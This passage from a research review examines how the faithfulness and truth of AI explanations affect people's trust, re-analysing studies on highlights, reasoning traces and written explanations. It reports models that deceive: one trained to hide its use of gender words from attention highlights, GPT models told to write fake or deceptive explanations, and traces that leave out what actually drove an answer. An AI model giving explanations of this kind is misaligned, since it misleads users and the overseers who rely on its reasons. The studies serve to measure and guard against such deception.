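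### Rating how faithful an explanation seems

In a master's thesis on hate speech detection, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) asked people about faithfulness directly. Eight raters judged 100 posts in four versions. The first showed only the label from BERT, the language model used as the classifier. The second had an explanation that a GPT model wrote on its own, and the third had a GPT explanation based on BERT's label. For the fourth, GPT also received SHAP scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to the label. The raters scored each version from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, which gives 9,600 ratings.

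The faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the thesis's "ground truth" for faithfulness, with correlations below 0.03. That ground truth consisted of words marked by human annotators, which measure plausibility. A rater who correctly recognised that an explanation named BERT's real reason would have lowered the correlation if the annotators had not marked that word. Aziz concludes that people could not reliably distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, but the correlations show only that the ratings did not follow the annotators' marks. Whether the ratings followed BERT's behaviour remains unknown.

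The version with SHAP scores comes closer to a real test because GPT had some information about what BERT used. Raters scored it slightly higher for faithfulness, by about 0.17 points. They may have sensed that the information was better, or the extra detail may have impressed them. Giving GPT shuffled SHAP scores for some posts would help show which. A deletion test on the words each explanation mentions would also give a better ground truth for the existing ratings.

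Aziz's results on trust do not depend on the flawed ground truth. Raters' average trust in wrong labels was 96–98% of their average trust in right ones. They also rated all three kinds of GPT explanation as more trustworthy than the label alone. However, the 9,600 ratings came from only eight people, and another eight might have been more suspicious.

### Noticing planted errors

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) had a much larger sample of 800 online participants. Each saw one image with a short description of a situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a reasoning trace. GPT-4V wrote the original traces, and the researchers checked that they were free of errors. They left some traces unchanged and planted one of three types of error in each of the others. An omission removed a step that the verdict depended on,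 a contradiction made one sentence conflict with an earlier one, and a hallucination added a detail found in neither the image nor the description.

Participants first said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Trace | Participants reporting an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
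|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

In clean traces, 15.5% of people reported an error that wasn't there. If the same share would report an error whether or not a trace contained one, some of the apparent detections were lucky guesses. On that assumption, about 28% of the other people noticed the omissions, 63% the contradictions and 60% the hallucinations.

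The wording of the question may have made omissions seem harder to notice than they are. A missing step is not clearly a factual or logical error, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing sentence was too obvious to state. They also gave the task to language models. One model detected 31% of omissions when given the participants' question and 79% when given definitions of the three kinds of error, with a false alarm rate of 20% in both cases. Park and colleagues did not test whether the definitions also helped people, though they might have.

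Participants reported errors more often when the verdict was wrong, but they were no better at telling flawed traces from clean ones. Half the verdicts matched the label in the dataset, which reflects the consensus of its annotators, and half did not. When the verdict was right by this standard, 4% of participants reported an error in a clean trace, compared with 27% when it was wrong. Some of these reports may not be false alarms, because reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict arguably contains an error. But reports also rose for traces with planted errors. For example, participants reported an error in 31% of traces with omissions when the verdict was right and 48% when it was wrong. The gap between omissions and clean traces was similar in both cases, at 27 and 21 percentage points.

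The verdict also influenced trust more than the quality of the reasoning did. The average trust rating was 4.45 for a clean trace with a right verdict, 3.02 for a trace with the same verdict but a hallucinated detail, and 1.97 for clean reasoning with a wrong verdict. People therefore placed more trust in bad reasoning for a verdict they probably shared than in sound reasoning for one they probably rejected. This is an understandable way to judge a moral adviser, but it would protect users much less on questions where they have no opinion about the answer.

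In the study by Park and colleagues, participants who reported an error in a flawed trace gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who saw a flawed trace but reported no error gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean traces. The paper overstates these results when it describes trust as decoupled from the detection of errors, since trust was lower when people noticed a problem. Some may have disliked the verdict first and then looked for an error. The main risk is that people miss the problem and trust the system as if the trace were clean. In 27.5% of cases with an omission, participants reported no error and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. An appendix gives higher figures for omissions, 42% with right verdicts and 35% with wrong ones. The two sets of figures can't both be right, but omissions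 have the highest rate in each.

The researchers also varied the tone of the traces by adding words such as "might" and "possibly", or "definitely" and "obvious". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged traces, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. A confident tone thus made people less likely to report errors, but average trust hardly changed across the three tones (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70). The error percentages appear to cover clean and flawed traces together, so part of the drop could reflect fewer false alarms. However, Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for omissions, where fewer reports mean more missed errors.

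### Omissions without a visible gap

The detection rates in Park and colleagues' study don't measure the share of unfaithful explanations that people would catch. A planted error is a flaw in the text, but a flawed trace can still be faithful. For example, a trace that contradicts itself may accurately reflect a muddled process. It was also unknown whether the study's clean traces were faithful. The researchers checked them against the image and for logical gaps, and paired the scenarios with both right and wrong verdicts to suit the experiment.

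They do support a more limited inference: if people overlook most omissions even when asked to look for errors, they will probably also overlook many of those that make explanations unfaithful. People found omissions harder to notice than false or inconsistent statements, and unfaithful explanations often mislead by leaving something out. *State over Tokens* lists the omission of critical factors as one of the two main ways traces are unfaithful, and the hint tests described earlier were designed to detect it.

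Unfaithful omissions may be harder to notice than planted ones. Park and colleagues removed a step that the argument needed, so an attentive reader could find the gap. Macar and colleagues examined 40 traces in which a DeepSeek model chose a wrong option that a professor had supposedly favoured, but never mentioned the professor. Such a trace can still contain a complete argument for the hinted answer. They copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish it 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible, so a reader would have no one step to object to. Across all the traces they generated, the word "wait", which can signal doubt, was also 30% less common when the model had received a hint, and a reader could hardly notice doubts that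 the model had not expressed.

The same team had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, changing only the name on each résumé to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Traces in such tests almost never mention gender or ethnicity, but the name changed how often particular reasons appeared. A recruiter who read one trace would find ordinary reasons, such as the applicant being overqualified. To detect the name's influence, the recruiter would have to compare many traces for the same résumé under different names.

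## How the faithfulness of highlighted words changes trust

People who cannot say whether an explanation is faithful may still trust a system less when its explanations are unfaithful, for instance because the highlighted words look odd. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) ran an early direct test of this on text in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. The master's thesis behind the paper, *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019), gives the raw counts, which affect how much weight some of the results deserve.

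### The offensive-tweet experiment

Participants imagined moderating the social media pages of a youth television channel. They labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive, then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets with a classifier's help. The second set was actually the same tweets in a new order, so the researchers could see who changed an answer. Participants then completed a trust questionnaire. Of the 327 people recruited, 286 finished the survey and passed an attention check.

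Each person saw one of three classifiers with faithful, random or no highlights, making nine conditions of 30 to 38 people. The best classifier was a neural network that got 97% of test tweets right. The medium one got 76%. It added up the weights of the words in a tweet, and the researchers deliberately made it worse by limiting each weight to +1 (towards "offensive") or −1. The worst classifier was the same kind of network as the best, but trained on reversed labels, and got 3% right.

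Highlights marked four words in each tweet, and the tweets averaged 14 or 15 words. The faithful highlights for the two networks came from L2X, a method that learns to pick the words that best determine the output. For the medium classifier, the researchers drew the four faithful highlights from the words that had counted towards the label. Random highlights marked any four words.

To check that the two kinds of highlights differed, the researchers measured label agreement on the highlighted words alone. With the best classifier, it was 0.98 for faithful highlights and 0.74 for random ones. The gaps were similar for the other two classifiers. Half the tweets were offensive, so 0.74 is well above the 0.50 expected from uninformative words. Four random words out of 14 often include one that matters. The experiment therefore compares very faithful highlights with partly faithful ones, which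 probably makes any effect of faithfulness look smaller.

### Stated trust

The scores below are averages over all 19 statements in Körber's questionnaire, and higher scores mean more trust.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.68 | 2.68 | 3.00 |
| 76% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| 3% | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.02 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. Without highlights, trust fell from 3.00 for the best classifier to 2.02 for the worst, and whatever the highlights, trust was never higher for a less accurate classifier than for a more accurate one. Faithful highlights did not raise trust in any of the classifiers. Their faithfulness made a difference only with the medium classifier, where trust was 0.42 lower with random highlights than with faithful ones, a gap of nearly one standard deviation.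 With the best classifier, both kinds of highlight lowered trust by about 0.3.

The result for the medium classifier is the firmer of the two. A t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the drop from faithful to random highlights. For the best classifier, the drop from no highlights to either kind gives about 0.01, which misses the threshold of 0.0056 that Papenmeier and colleagues set to allow for multiple comparisons. (They used a different test, so their own p-values will differ somewhat.)

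The tweets also differed between conditions more than random assignment would usually produce. Each person saw one of ten sets of 15 tweets. With the best classifier, 19 of the 32 people who saw random highlights had one of the same two sets, compared with 5 of the 30 who saw faithful highlights. Part of any difference between these groups could therefore come from the tweets.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they understood the classifier's decisions and the reasons for them. For the best classifier, confidence was highest without highlights (4.15), followed by faithful highlights (3.94) and random ones (3.73). Participants who saw no reasons were thus the most confident that they understood them, presumably because the labels matched their own. Predictability ratings were similarly unreliable. The worst classifier almost always gave the opposite label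 to the best one, so anyone who noticed the reversal could predict both equally well. Yet without highlights, participants rated the worst classifier's predictability at 2.1 and the best classifier's at 3.2.

### What people did with the labels

The behavioural results look more worrying for faithful highlights. When participants had labelled a tweet correctly and the best classifier then mislabelled it, they switched to the wrong label in 36% of cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. Faithful highlights may have led people into errors, which could happen if the words that misled the classifier also seemed to a person to support the wrong label, such as a swear word in a friendly tweet.

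But a classifier that is right 97% of the time offers few chances to follow it into an error. Of the 30 people who saw it with faithful highlights, 16 saw no mistake at all. The counts in Papenmeier's thesis imply the following totals:

| Change of answer | Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From right to the classifier's wrong label | 97% | 4 of 11 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 17 |
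| From right to the classifier's wrong label | 76% | 10 of 86 | 9 of 84 | 7 of 76 |
| From wrong to the classifier's right label | 97% | 32 of 105 | 22 of 104 | 31 of 98 |
| From wrong to the classifier's right label | 76% | 22 of 70 | 17 of 80 | 20 of 67 |

The rate of 0.36 comes from only four switches in 11 opportunities. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the difference between faithful highlights and none as significant, but an exact test comparing 4 of 11 with 1 of 17 gives a p-value of about 0.06. The medium classifier made several mistakes per person, which gave about six times as many opportunities to be misled, and its three rates are close together at 12%, 11% and 9%. The thesis warns that the samples for the best classifier are small.

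The lower half of the table rests on more data. Across both classifiers, people accepted a right correction in 31% of cases with faithful highlights, 31% with no highlights and 21% with random ones. The difference between faithful and random highlights has a p-value of about 0.04 if every case counts as independent, an assumption that makes the evidence look stronger than it is because each person contributed several cases. (The paper gives slightly different rates from the thesis, but random highlights have the lowest rate in both.) With the medium classifier, participants who saw random highlights abandoned a right answer 12 times even though the classifier agreed with it, compared with twice in each of the other two groups. The most likely harm from random highlights in this experiment is therefore that people ignored good advice.

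People reported the most trust in the best classifier when they saw no highlights, but they followed its mistakes most often when they saw faithful ones. To explain this, Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people at a copying machine complied with a request more often when they heard a reason for it, even an empty one. Participants may likewise have labelled tweets without much thought and reflected on the classifier only at the questionnaire. But random highlights should then have been about as persuasive as faithful ones, and they were less so. With only four switches to explain, the disagreement between stated trust and behaviour may be chance.

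Papenmeier, Kern, Englebienne and Seifert published a larger study in 2022, *It's Complicated*, with 959 participants, three classifiers and three types of explanation. The effect of explanations on trust again depended on the classifier's accuracy, and the trust participants reported again differed from their behaviour.

### Violated expectations

Papenmeier and colleagues attribute the trust scores to what they call an expectation mismatch. People assume that a classifier reasons roughly as they would. Wrong labels and highlights on words that seem irrelevant both violate that expectation. Participants who saw the medium classifier with random highlights met both violations, and their trust fell. The best classifier without highlights produced almost no violations, which would explain why participants trusted it most.

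The account fits the other results in the table less well. Random highlights should violate expectations more than faithful ones with any classifier, but people trusted the best classifier equally with either kind. Faithful highlights lowered trust in the best classifier and left it unchanged in the medium one. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that faithful highlights helped people understand the medium classifier's mistakes, which offset the loss of trust. That is possible, but they did not measure expectations, so they could only fit the account to the trust scores afterwards.

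In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had 218 people read six job applicants' CVs, each with an AI's score for the applicant's suitability. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score. After each applicant, participants rated their trust and whether the score was what they expected, both from 1 to 5.

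Inaccurate scores raised expectation violation by 0.62 points, and each point of violation went with 0.72 points less trust. The product, 0.45, is almost exactly the 0.44 points of trust that accuracy added in total, so statistically, violated expectations account for the whole effect of accuracy on trust. The causal claim is weaker because people rated expectation violation and trust after seeing the same score, and someone who already distrusted the algorithm might well say that its score was unexpected. Hunsicker and colleagues had also preregistered a different causal order and changed it while writing the paper.

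Hunsicker and colleagues' results for explanations go against a simple version of the account. When scores were inaccurate, the bars in the charts were too low as well, so an applicant with an above-average grade might have a strongly negative bar for it. The charts did not increase expectation violation, and people who saw them stayed closer to the inaccurate scores, although the researchers had expected people to compare the chart with the CV and notice the error. The charts also raised people's feeling that they understood the algorithm, from 2.58 to 3.04. A wrong explanation may therefore not violate people's expectations if the error is hard to spot. A highlighted "the" in a tweet is easy to notice, which may be why random highlights lowered trust in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment.

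Hunsicker and colleagues did not vary faithfulness. Their charts matched the scores they explained, whether the scores were right or wrong. The study therefore supports the idea that unexpected outputs lower trust, but it does not show how unfaithful highlights affect it.

### Random words are also implausible

Random highlights are less faithful than real ones, but they also look less sensible. Papenmeier and colleagues changed both properties at once and measured only one, so nobody can tell from their results which property lowered trust. They acknowledge that they did not test highlights that look meaningful but misrepresent the classifier.

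The way they made the highlights tied the two properties closely together. Suppose an offensive tweet has 15 words, of which eight count towards "offensive" and one of those eight is a swear word. A faithful highlight for the medium classifier marks four of the eight, so it includes the swear word half the time. A random highlight marks four of all 15 words, so it includes the swear word 27% of the time. A participant with no interest in how the classifier works would still prefer the faithful highlights, because they mark the swear word more often.

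The worst classifier comes close to separating faithfulness from appearance. Its faithful highlights presumably marked swear words as the reason for the label "not offensive", which is accurate but looks absurd. Trust was no higher with these highlights than with randomly highlighted words (1.92 and 1.95). This fits the idea that trust depends on how highlights look, but the labels were so bad that trust had little room to fall further.

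People's accounts also suggest that an explanation's appearance affects their trust. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, a 2026 study of fake-review detection, participants saw no logical connection between the highlighted words and the classification. The highlights seemed arbitrary, which made the explanation less credible and raised doubts about how the classifier worked. Participants found explanations written in sentences clearer and more convincing. They could make all of these complaints without knowing whether the highlighted words had influenced the classifier.

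### Highlights that hide a cause

To separate faithfulness from plausibility, researchers need highlights that look sensible but leave out something important. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues made such highlights in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) by training a model to hide words it used.

The model read short biographies and decided whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which encouraged the model to rely on words such as "Ms." and "he". Normally it gave about half its attention to these words, so attention highlights would expose them. The researchers then added a penalty to the training objective:

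penalty = −λ × log(1 − share of attention on gender words)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is about 0.69 when half the attention falls on gender words and 0.01 when 1% does. With λ at 0.1, the share of attention on gender words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Models trained on biographies without gender words reached only 93.3%, so the altered model must still have been using those words. It could do so because this type of network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention. In "Ms. X practices medicine", a highlight on "medicine" can therefore carry information about "Ms."

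Three graduate students, who did not know about the research, looked at 50 biographies with each of three kinds of highlight. The third kind came from an earlier method that usually put all the attention on a single uninformative word. For each biography, the students judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they answered, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

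| Highlights | Predictions that students thought gender had influenced | Rating of the highlights (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Trained to hide gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| One uninformative word | 0% | 1.00 |

The highlights in the last two rows are both unfaithful about gender and differ mainly in how sensible they look. The students rated the sensible-looking highlights almost as highly as the original ones and gave the uninformative ones the lowest possible score. If Papenmeier and colleagues' participants judged highlights in the same way, the random words lowered their trust because they looked wrong.

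With three raters, though, the averages of 3.00 and 2.67 mean totals of 9 and 8 points, so one student's choice of a neighbouring answer accounts for the whole difference. The much lower average of 1.00 means that all three gave the lowest score. The 66% does not measure accuracy either, because Pruthi and colleagues did not establish which of the 50 predictions depended on gender. The students also rated the highlights, not the model, so a student could consider the original highlights an accurate account of the model and distrust the model for that reason.

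*How do I fool you?* (2019) measured trust in the model itself, using explanations that were not text highlights. In it, 41 domain experts said whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. Experts who saw how the model really worked found it untrustworthy, but two misleading explanations persuaded people to trust it. The answers depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. Here the faithful explanation lowered trust, whereas in the tweet experiment faithful highlights did better than random ones or about as well. Both results make sense if people judge the reasons they are shown and assume those are the model's real reasons.

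### Random highlights can also raise reliance

Nonsensical highlights do not always reduce trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. A classifier that was right 87% of the time gave each word a weight. One group saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted, while another saw the same number of words highlighted at random. Each condition had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each.

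Participants followed the classifier's label in 78.7% of cases with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones. Both rates were significantly higher than with the label alone. Judging from Lai and Tan's accuracy figures, people followed the label alone about 65% of the time. By that estimate, random highlights added about 8 percentage points, and real highlights added another 5. In the tweet experiment, however, random highlights made people less willing to accept correct suggestions than they were with no highlights.

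The difference may come from how well people could do the task alone. Lai and Tan's participants were right 51.1% of the time without help, which is no better than guessing. They did not know well which words indicate a fake review, so randomly highlighted words could look like a pattern they had missed. Most people know what makes a tweet offensive and can see that "website" is a poor reason to call one offensive. If this explanation is right, unfaithful highlights are most persuasive in the tasks where users need the most help.

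Real highlights did not clearly help people tell right labels from wrong ones either. Participants followed right labels more often than wrong ones in every condition, but the difference was significant with random highlights (p = 0.015) and not with real ones. Lai and Tan did not test whether the size of this difference changed between random and real highlights. The result is therefore only a hint that faithful highlights make wrong labels more convincing, as were the four switches in the tweet experiment.

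More faithful highlights also do not necessarily increase trust. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) considered only tasks on which attention is faithful. Its attention-based explanations still did not increase trust, while other kinds of explanation increased it significantly.

To settle the matter, an experiment would need to vary faithfulness and plausibility separately. In the sports club's case, one group of moderators would see "referee" highlighted in the cake post, which is faithful but looks like a malfunction. A second group would see "kill" highlighted, which looks sensible but played no part in the flag. If trust depends on plausibility, the second group will trust the classifier more, even though the highlighting misleads them about why it flags posts.

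## How false written explanations change trust

A highlight makes a single claim, that certain words mattered to the output. A sentence can make claims about anything, so a written explanation can mislead in more ways. Suppose the sports club's moderator receives one of these explanations for the flag on the cake post:

- "The classifier flagged this post because of the words 'could kill'." This is a false account of the model. The words are in the post, but the classifier reacted to "referee".
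- "The classifier flagged this post because of 'referee', which is a term of abuse." This is a faithful account of the model, but it contains a false claim about the world.
- "The classifier flagged this post because it found the post offensive." This gives no information, since the moderator already knew it.

Only the explanation that cites "could kill" is unfaithful, and it is also the hardest to detect. The moderator can disprove the claim about "referee" with a dictionary, and a careful reader can see that the last sentence is empty. But the moderator would have to try other posts to find out that "could kill" played no part. An honest designer can also produce an explanation that makes a false claim about the world. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) points out that explaining the behaviour of a system that is wrong may inadvertently mislead people.

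Experiments on "fake", "bogus", "placebic", "deceptive" and "adversarial" explanations test different kinds of falsehood, so a result for one kind may not hold for another.

### False accounts of the model

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline. Participants read a snippet of a news article and then 11 suggested headlines, one at a time, nearly all written by GPT-3.5. Some suggestions had no explanation, and others had one before or after the headline. Two had deliberately false explanations. For one, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to give a "completely fake explanation" that differed from the logic it had followed. For the other, they told it to invent an explanation that referred to unrelated articles. They also added to one suggestion a claim that the assistant had thought deeply and considered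 many possibilities, with no reason for the headline.

After each suggestion, participants rated the statement "I trust this assistant" from 1 to 5. The average was close to 4, and the style of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.60). When participants then ranked some of the suggestions side by side by how trustworthy they seemed, they placed the false explanations clearly below the supposedly honest ones. But they ranked the claim of deep thought even lower than the one false explanation they compared it with.

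The ratings are closer to ordinary chatbot use, where people usually see one answer with one explanation. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may spot misleading replies when comparing them but are poor at catching them when they see one reply alone. The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look, because participants agreed with almost everything, which left little room for differences, and had nothing to lose by trusting a headline they could judge for themselves.

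The ranking also does not show that people recognised unfaithfulness. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the honest explanations were faithful, which they acknowledge as a limitation. GPT-3.5 may have had no access to the logic it was supposed to avoid, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that it had not used. Both sets of explanations may therefore have been unfaithful, and we know only that the instructions differed. A model that has to make up a reason may also write something odd. Participants commented that irrelevant information was a reason for distrust, and an explanation based on unrelated articles is likely to contain some. Each instruction also produced its own headline, so people may partly have ranked the headlines.

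*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) controlled more firmly what was false. It was an earlier study by the group that later compared questionnaires with behaviour. The 80 participants were given ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, each of which had finished first or last. They read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of the song and guessed the result. They could then change their answers after seeing predictions from an AI that had supposedly learned from artists' names, countries and lyrics.

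The AI was fictitious. The researchers calculated its predictions from each participant's own guesses, so that five of the ten were right and about half contradicted the participant. Half the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction. For each one, the researchers picked a random line of the lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked for an explanation. One line, from an Austrian song, meant "I already thought it was far too late". ChatGPT wrote that it suggested determination and perseverance, and that this would appeal to many people.

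| | Without explanations (40 people) | With explanations (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreements in which people switched to the AI's answer | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| The same, when the AI was right | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The same, when the AI was wrong | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| People who switched at least once | 10 | 7 |
| Median trust score (−2 to 2) | −0.55 (16 people) | −0.22 (15 people) |

None of these differences is significant. Each person disagreed with the AI on only four or five songs, so a switch ratio of 0.08 means roughly 15 switches in each group. The trust scores come from the 31 people who completed the questionnaire, and answers to another question conflict with them, because people who had seen explanations were more pessimistic about the AI's chances of picking the next winner. Spillner and colleagues interpret the pattern as a mismatch between stated trust and behaviour, but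 chance could also have produced it. The group that received explanations had already taken longer and guessed better before seeing any, with 70% right against 63% in the other group.

The study also had no faithful explanations for comparison. It couldn't have included any because the predictions were simulated, and the true explanation was that the researchers had chosen the answer. The results therefore can't show whether people trust unfaithful explanations more or less than faithful ones.

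Of the 23 participants who commented on how plausible the explanations were, only two called them implausible. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo, although participants had learned that the AI used only names, countries and lyrics. Nobody pointed out this discrepancy, and a few participants concluded that the AI had considered the music. One participant noticed that the explanations for different songs contradicted one another, which someone who reads only one explanation cannot detect.

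### Explanations without information

If any text that looks like a reason raises trust, the content of an explanation may hardly matter. This idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which coined the term "placebic" information, after the placebo. In the copying-machine experiment mentioned earlier, experimenters asked to go first. Some gave no reason, some said they had to make copies, and others said they were in a rush.

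When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. The empty reason raised agreement only when the favour was small. The 120 people were spread over six conditions, so each percentage is rough. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by Folkes, also found that the kind of reason mattered, which is hard to explain if people do not listen to reasons at all.

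In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in a mock-up diet app. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten read that the algorithm used the details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional values, and also saw the system's confidence in its recommendation.

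| Number of people, out of 10 | No explanation | Empty explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that the app and its algorithm were trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight of the ten people who saw empty explanations felt that they understood the algorithm, though they had learned nothing about it. Informative explanations had some advantage, since six people who saw them strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three who saw empty ones. Eiband and colleagues did not test their results for significance because the groups were small. All the participants had a background in IT.

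The salad result has another weakness. One of the empty explanations told people that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is empty, but the promise is not. Everyone who chose the salad in this group said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. If the group without explanations never saw that promise, the promise alone could account for the four salads. (Even without this problem, an exact test comparing none of ten with four of ten gives a p-value of about 0.09.)

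The informative explanations were not faithful either, because the mock-up had no algorithm for them to describe. The experiment compares giving people information with giving them none, and suggests that the difference affected their trust only slightly.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies include a group with empty explanations. Without one, researchers can't tell whether trust rose because of an explanation's content or its mere presence. Spillner and colleagues' study has this problem, so even if the higher trust scores were real, the random lyrics might not have caused them.

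Explanations that give no real reason do not always increase trust. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the claim of deep thought ranked low, and some participants even named it as a reason for distrust. They saw it next to real reasons, whereas the people at the copying machine and the users of the diet app were each given only one version. People may need a comparison to notice that a reason is missing.

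### False claims about the world

Explanations that make false claims about facts have produced the clearest effects, in much larger experiments. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each, for 11,780 observations. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and the other also saw an explanation.

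GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...", regardless of whether the headline was true. One false headline stated that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had made no such announcement. The deceptive one called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour for a campaign named "Abortion Without Apology".

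Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and deceptive explanations raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, Danry and colleagues report that wrong verdicts lowered belief by 1.72 points and deceptive explanations lowered it by another 0.72. The figures for true headlines look like interaction terms, which are adjustments to the figures for false headlines. If so, the net drops are about 1.0 and 0.4. On either reading, wrong verdicts misled people more when they came with deceptive explanations.

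The claim in the paper's title comes from another comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, but the difference may have a simpler cause. A person who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point if the AI agrees, but down by three if it disagrees. If most people's initial ratings are correct, wrong verdicts can change them more. The comparison between wrong verdicts with and without explanations does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that false explanations persuade people.

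Some explanations would not have supported the verdict even if they were true. A bus tour, for example, would not prove that anyone had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". For false headlines, these illogical explanations left belief 0.35 points lower than logical ones did, so people seem to have noticed some of the gaps. For true headlines, deceptive explanations aim to lower belief, and the illogical ones showed no sign of being less effective. Belief was again lower than with logical explanations, by 0.31 points, though the difference was not significant. This weakens Danry and colleagues' case for training in logic as a defence.

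People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by wrong verdicts given without an explanation, but the additional effect of explanations did not depend significantly on trust. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence, but participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel informed, as empty explanations apparently did in the diet app.

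An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), includes a second experiment with trivia, which brings the total to 1,192 participants. It gives the example "The black box in a plane is black", which it lists as true. The "honest" explanation is that the box has a matte black coating, and the "deceptive" one is that it is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so the labels are reversed. The published results cover only headlines, but the mistake shows that studies of false claims depend on the researchers' own fact-checking.

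Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, used exam questions instead of news. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and a written explanation. Ten of the answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong and came with misleading explanations. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

In about 65% of cases, people said they relied on the explanation. Average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which was not a significant difference. When people said they relied on their own knowledge instead, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that users who judge by the explanation cannot detect the errors. This partly follows from how the researchers divided the cases, because a person who recognises a wrong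 answer will tend to credit their own knowledge. Across all cases, trust was 4.38 for wrong answers and 4.75 for right ones, so people did tell them apart a little.

The effect of wrong answers on trust depended on the question. For easy questions, trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. For hard questions, trust in wrong answers was 4.72, slightly higher than in right ones. People also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), but trusted them much less than right ones in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98). Over the 40 questions, average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

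Fan and colleagues changed the answer and the explanation together, and no group saw answers alone, so people might have trusted the wrong answers to hard questions just as much without any explanation. The researchers also removed the explanations that a language model rated least trustworthy, so participants saw an unusually convincing selection.

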